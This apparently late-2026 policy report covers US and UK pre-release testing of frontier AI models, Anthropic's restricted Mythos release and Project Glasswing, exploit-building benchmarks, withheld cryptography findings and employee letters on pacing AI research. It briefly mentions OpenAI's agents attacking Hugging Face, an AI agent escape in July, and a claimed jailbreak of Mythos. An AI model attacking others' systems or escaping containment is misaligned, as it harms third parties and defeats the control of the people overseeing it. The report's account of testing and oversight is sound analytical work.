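4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose the organizations that get the model next, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and utilities.

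5. **No mandatory license.** Nothing in this part of the order authorizes the government to require a license, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model.

The government can have access for at most 30 days, but the company doesn't have to wait that long. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer can therefore avoid a delay by giving officials the model while it runs its own final checks. If those checks take a month, it can hand over the model at the start of that month and still release it on the original date. Waiting until the checks are done could delay the release by up to a month.

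The order is designed mostly to give defenders a head start. A bank with early access to a model could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers get the same tool. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding such flaws and distributing fixes. Pacing releases this way is useful against hackers but does not slow training. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking, or one whose only problem was poor alignment.

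Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that declines risks closer national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. They add that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a business that is left out may never learn whether it failed a security standard or simply was not asked.

Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, objects that the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take more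 time and considers the delay manageable, but the 30-day limit leaves little to spare if the assessor also has to examine individual models.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until the beginning of August to turn the order into a working framework. On August 3 a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported confirmation that the text was final and that officials would discuss it with companies the next day.

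Companies had already seen a draft and asked for changes. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials at the meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covers.

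Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or received briefings. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites them as saying that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. One source later said that the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making a new frontier model. Several officials take part in each review, and no single office is responsible for it. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. The order itself does not restrict a developer's internal use of a finished model, but these limits could do so briefly if they apply to the developer's own staff.

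The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. If someone discovers a danger after release, a company can withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall copies of an open one.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. Testing roughly what customers will use makes the findings more relevant. But a serious problem found that late is hard to act on, and the company may have been using the model internally for months. An internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack would probably never reach this kind of review. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

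People who disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), objecting to rules that were both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* also raises the concern that companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

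Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on it, and adversaries would learn which abilities worry Washington most. That does not explain why the rest of the procedure is secret, such as who reviews a model or how a company becomes a trusted partner. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

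### CAISI stops publishing

In May, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing, but the June 2 order does not mention CAISI. About a week after the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

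CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the center's role, while Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down.

The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November AP reported that it still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. AP also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the center to soften findings inconvenient for the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

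It still issues general advice, such as the ten voluntary practices it released with the NSA and CISA for incidents during training and testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). They include shutting down unwanted behavior, confirming that AI agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The practices are relevant to escapes like the one in July, but the public learns nothing from them about how any particular model performed.

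Companies in a trust dilemma also lose a neutral source of information about their rivals' models. The June order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so companies may still learn something. Outsiders cannot tell what the companies learn or whether they all get the same information.

### The dispute over who tests first

Britain has no major frontier company, but leading developers have let UK AISI test their models before release since its founding in 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute access to a new model, Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organizations.

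Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was already policy for every new frontier model.

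According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on September 22, two days before Politico's report, so losing a British test evidently did not stop them.

Britain regained access within weeks. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that on October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was confident that the access would continue but admitted that a country relying on another's technology had to be realistic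 about how long such an arrangement would last.

The US government has a reasonable claim to test a model first when the model could expose flaws in American systems. But UK AISI, which has about eight times CAISI's budget, might catch problems that CAISI misses, and if it tests second, its findings may come too late for the developer to respond.

### Whether testing has delayed a release

Anthropic had worked with officials on a controlled rollout before it widely released Fable 5, a version of its newest model with safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick placed both under export controls, which barred their use abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic then took both models offline for all users, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

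An administration official told Axios that the government restricted foreign access to Mythos because another company had claimed it could jailbreak the model, meaning get around its safeguards, and officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The restriction used export law and came after the launch. It applied only to Anthropic, while OpenAI's leading models remained available although they had shown comparable abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

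Two weeks later OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) describes it as the first known case of the US government directly influencing a major commercial model's schedule before launch. About 20 business customers were expected to get a preview while agencies reviewed the model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would approve access customer by customer. But the Reuters account in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* mentions only that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

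This was a real delay, though OpenAI expected it to last only weeks. But none of these accounts mentions a government test that found a problem. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had passed its internal tests and stayed below its highest threshold for cyber risk. Anthropic had just refused a request to pause, and all its customers had lost access to its best models as a result. The timing suggests that OpenAI cooperated at least partly to avoid the same treatment, which it had good reason to do whatever the tests showed.

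The White House disputes that it controls releases. An official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. By then Anthropic had regained access after weeks of negotiations, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had presented Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Sacks called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if there is too much bureaucracy.

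Testing has changed products in smaller ways. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described fixing weaknesses that American and British government testers had found in their systems. Neither company said it had postponed a launch as a result. There is no documented case of a government test result delaying a release in the United States or Britain. A delay could have happened in private, especially since CAISI stopped publishing. A company that fixes a fault before its planned launch date has little reason to announce it, and a classified review would prevent officials from disclosing it.

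## Holding back dangerous capabilities from public release

Frontier companies have also held models back on their own initiative. They usually give a small group access first, then widen it as they learn more about the risks or as defenders prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In December 2026 both companies also withheld details of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

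### GPT-2 and the first staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It therefore withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published one with 124 million. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

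Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers early access to larger versions. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average, compared with 6.72 for the August version, which suggested that the final release added little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

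Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. It did show how briefly one company can keep a capability to itself. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size model, two students at Brown University published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Each step was also irreversible, because OpenAI published the weights. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let customers use the model only through its own servers, so it could cut off anyone who misused it. Anthropic relied on the same kind of control six years later.

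### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

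Anthropic could not offer these abilities to everyone without also offering them to attackers. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may type the same request, so a filter may block the engineer or let the attacker through. Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough.

Some skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from building exploits, the working attacks that use those flaws. On a combined score from about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a heavily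 audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The restriction therefore mainly withheld exploit building from the public. This was sensible because attackers need exploits, while defenders find them useful for confirming that a flaw is real but can often fix the flaw without one.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access. It began on April 7, 2026, with 11 outside partners (including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

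On June 2 the company announced about 150 more participants, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic reported that by May 22 the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Epoch AI points out that some of the increase may have come from the $100 million of free usage rather than from the model, since the same sum would have paid for a great deal of searching with earlier models too.

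Flaws took longer to fix than to find. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By May 22 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 percent, according to its running tally (Anthropic, 2026). These numbers are rough because some reports were just days old, more than half had gone out without an independent check, and projects sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. The security company VulnCheck also found several fixes that seem to predate Anthropic's reports. Still, early access helped defenders find flaws much faster than they could fix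 them.

Anthropic handled the flaws through coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice among security researchers. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. The usual deadline for publishing is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies this practice to open-source software and to closed software the company has permission to examine.

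Anthropic also publishes a hash of each unpublished finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. This lets outsiders verify part of what the company did without giving attackers the details early.

### How long the head start lasted

The answer depends on whether one counts until a rival had a comparable model or until anyone could download one.

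| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces access for roughly 50 organizations | 0 |
| About April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which is weaker at building exploits | 16 |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organizations | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with cyber abilities blocked | 63 |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6, which is about as good at building exploits | 93 |
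| August | Z.AI launches GLM-5.3, an open model close to Mythos on one exploit test | 116 to 146 |

The version of Mythos Preview that defenders received was much better at building exploits than GPT-5.5. The two had looked evenly matched at first, partly because some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Anthropic's model. GPT-5.6 closed most of that gap. In the results accompanying OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), it scored 73.5 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, compared with 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 47.9 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, also did better than the newer Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

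By this measure, the head start lasted 93 days. Many launch partners had several weeks more because they had used the model before the announcement. The organizations that joined in June had at most 37 days, and they first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic predicted that month that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and the first company had one five weeks later.

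However, OpenAI's release did not give everyone the same hacking ability. The company ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, and the public version blocks far more suspicious activity than earlier models did. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows that the company had already restricted a specialized model to defenders of critical infrastructure in May. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its new Astra model's strongest cyber abilities would initially go only to trusted testers. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had thus adopted much the same approach.

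Open models offer no such control, because users can remove their safeguards. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It described this gap as time for defenders to prepare. That month UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

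GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos, building working attacks in 12 percent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It did less well on long attacks, completing only three of 13 simulated scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular, but it refused none of the offensive tasks. Defenders therefore had about four to five months before a similar ability to build exploits became available without dependable safeguards.

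OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies similarly warned in an August letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

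These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so developers can't correct them with a few lines of code, as they usually can with a software flaw. The affected cryptography has to be replaced wherever it is in use. NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, are already available as replacements and rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. On December 2 the NSA had called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make the move in several years, but rescheduled it for the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

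Both competitors could stay silent here because neither had to postpone a product or give up customers to do so. Publishing first might have brought one of them some prestige, but it would also have helped attackers while the company's own systems were still moving to the new standards. Each had good reason to stay silent whatever the other did, which is not true of slowing down in either version of the two-company race.

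The companies could also follow a custom from the security industry, where firms that compete for customers routinely delay publishing a flaw until a fix exists. This is not seen as giving up on competing. In this case, the government could receive both companies' reports and advise on timing, so neither company had to rely entirely on the other's word.

The December case still lacks some of the safeguards of ordinary coordinated disclosure. No single maintainer can issue a fix, and the companies set no date for publishing the details. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or whether the secrecy is justified. Organizations that do not know which algorithm is weak will struggle to decide which systems to replace first, though naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look.

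Anthropic did publish some such work in July, when it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so the case for withholding them is much stronger. But if two companies could find such weaknesses separately, others may too, and secrecy protects people only until they do.

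### Who gets the head start

Restricted access gives the chosen organizations an advantage. The first Glasswing partners Anthropic picked included some of the world's largest technology companies, among them Amazon and Google, which are major investors in Anthropic. Others, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so smaller rivals had to compete without the best tool. A company could use safety as a reason to favor its most valuable customers, and keeping a product from the rest of the market might itself restrain trade.

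In Anthropic's defense, a general release would have given attackers the model too, and any limited release leaves someone out. Fixes to widely used software protect even people who never had access to the model. Anthropic made its choice alone, and US antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, usually lets a company choose its own customers but treats agreements among competitors more strictly. Access has widened since the initial release, and security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October.

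This addresses the legal objection better than the fairness objection, since Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In April the company suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for such work. If that body also chose who got access, outsiders would have less reason to suspect commercial favoritism.

Governments can also restrict who has access. The June export controls on Mythos 5 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The controls did not cover Mythos Preview, so defenders abroad could keep using the older model but not its successor.

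### Why development continues

A company that withholds a model can keep training better ones. OpenAI presented GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, within seven months of finishing GPT-2's staged release. Anthropic had Mythos 5 ready two months after it restricted Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 and *Claude Mythos 5.2* followed, also only for vetted organizations.

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own AI research. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, the average researcher who used it generated more than twice as much output per day as at GPT-5.5's peak. OpenAI cautions that heavier use is not itself a measure of research progress. GPT-5.6 also scored 57.9 percent on OpenAI's index of AI research tasks, compared with 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A company that serves a model to few outside users can also spend more of its compute on research.

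Lost sales could slow a company indirectly by leaving it less money for compute. Anthropic limited that loss while still withholding the dangerous abilities from the public. It planned to charge Glasswing participants once their free usage ran out, and it soon had a version, Fable 5, to sell to everyone else. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

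The December statement did include a limit on internal use. Both companies are strengthening safeguards on their internal and commercial models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The limit applies only to that work, not to training more capable models. The companies also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

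## The employees' statement of July 2026 and earlier open letters

Restricting who can use a finished model does not slow research on the next one. Since 2023, researchers have used open letters to ask for limits on that research. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the means to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request the same day, but there is no public evidence that any company delayed a training run or a launch because of it.

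### Four letters from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. No frontier company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not attribute this to the letter, which he criticized as short on technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

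Most of those signers worked outside the companies that would have had to stop. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, and this time the companies' leaders signed too. Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, joined hundreds of academics. They could all agree partly because the statement included no specific demands. The White House pledges followed in July and Britain's first AI safety summit in November, but both governments had met the companies' chief executives before the statement came out.

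*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2024, had only 13 signers, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They included current and former employees, and six withheld their names. The signers asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. OpenAI's exit terms had threatened former employees' equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI had begun to release people from those terms in May, after press reports, so the letter did not cause that change. California later gave whistleblowers at frontier companies some legal protection.

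In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stricter demand in a new statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. No frontier company accepted the ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to TheWrap. The bill is weak evidence of the influence of the institute's statement, because it came eleven months later and the Hugging Face attack happened in between.

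### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so the statement was not a revolt by staff against their managers.

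*Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society may then need more time, the signers wrote, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

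The statement is a request for preparation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not specify the tools, who should build them, by when, or what would justify using them. Jason Wolfe, a signer at OpenAI, suggested starting with more openness about training runs and companies' internal use of their models, then working on ways for countries to verify each other's restraint.

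The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). A July 28 copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list shows where the first signers worked.

| Employer | Signatures on July 28 | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah |
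| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research |
| Others | 18 | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI |

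Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed later, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

The signers were a small part of the workforce. Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, divided slightly later signature counts by staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, since some of Google's signers worked outside DeepMind. People who did not sign may still have agreed, but the list is better evidence of research leaders' views than of most employees' views.

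The signers disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might become necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Sutskever warned that a badly designed system could make things worse. The number of signatures therefore measures support for being able to slow down, but is little evidence of when the signers would want to do so.

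Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was too mild. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity, and he wanted the signers to ask for an option to stop automated AI research before it accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with Soares about the danger but thinks many signers would have rejected a statement that used the word "stop". That seems likely, given how much Gao and Sawyer disagree. The vague wording attracted more signers, but it also made the request easy to endorse without doing anything.

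### Why signing together matters

Many insiders had these worries before July 2026 without knowing how many of their competitors shared them. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic would all prefer to slow down, but each group believes the other wants to race, neither will propose a deal. A public list with names from both companies corrects that belief, and each group can see that the other has read it.

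In the two-company race, this can change the outcome of a trust dilemma. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to slow down. Slowing down is worth 1.2 on average and racing 1.4, so the company races. If seeing the rival's chief scientist on the list raises its estimate to 60 percent, slowing down is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so it slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma the list makes no difference, because racing is worth more whatever the rival does.

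The statement puts no obligation on a company that endorses it, though, so a company could sign while still intending to keep racing. Rivals should therefore not read too much into a signature. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers, 267 people, withheld their names, so their colleagues learned only that someone at the company agreed.

Employees can call for a slowdown more easily than their companies can. If one company calls for slower progress alone, competitors and investors may suspect that it has fallen behind or wants rules that hurt its rivals. Companies that promise each other to slow down may violate antitrust law. Employees who sign a petition to the government in a personal capacity are not making a deal about their companies' output, and when employees of rival companies sign too, they are harder to dismiss as one company's lobbyists. But most signers can't commit their employers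 to anything.

Employees have more influence when they threaten to leave. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they might quit unless the board resigned and brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within days. *Pacing the Frontier* included no such threat, and it asked something of the government, which does not depend on the signers' work.

### How companies and officials responded

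OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition and connected it to its own research on recursive self-improvement. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment for Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that, on the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg argued for giving many people access to "personal superintelligence" so that a few companies and governments could not control the technology.

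Altman did not sign but told reporters that OpenAI agreed with many of the principles, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In a podcast released on July 28, he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Exame's *Amodei e outros 1.200 funcionários de IA pedem que EUA freiem tecnologia* (2026) reports his condition that coordination must not lead to collusion or to regulation that serves the leading labs. OpenAI delayed training runs that summer because of the Hugging Face attack, not the statement.

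That week Altman met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He had also talked with the White House about building pacing tools the government could use later. These talks closely match the signers' request. But OpenAI had helped write that request, and Financial Express described the meetings as already expected, so the talks may reflect what OpenAI wanted from Washington rather than any effect of the signatures.

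The response most clearly tied to the statement came from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), he endorsed the statement by name on August 4 and called for mandatory rules, which the signers had not requested. A month later, five state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the companies to negotiate it jointly and let third parties verify it, because the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They used the phrase "pace the frontier" but did not mention the employees, and gave the recent hacking incidents as their reason.

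President Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September, after Amodei had called for slower development, and said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that emergency regulation would make the US lose the AI race to China. Neither man addressed the employees' narrower July request, which would have let the government prepare without slowing anything yet.

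### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later, on September 8. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

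Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. This makes a financial motive less likely, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competition but did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets.

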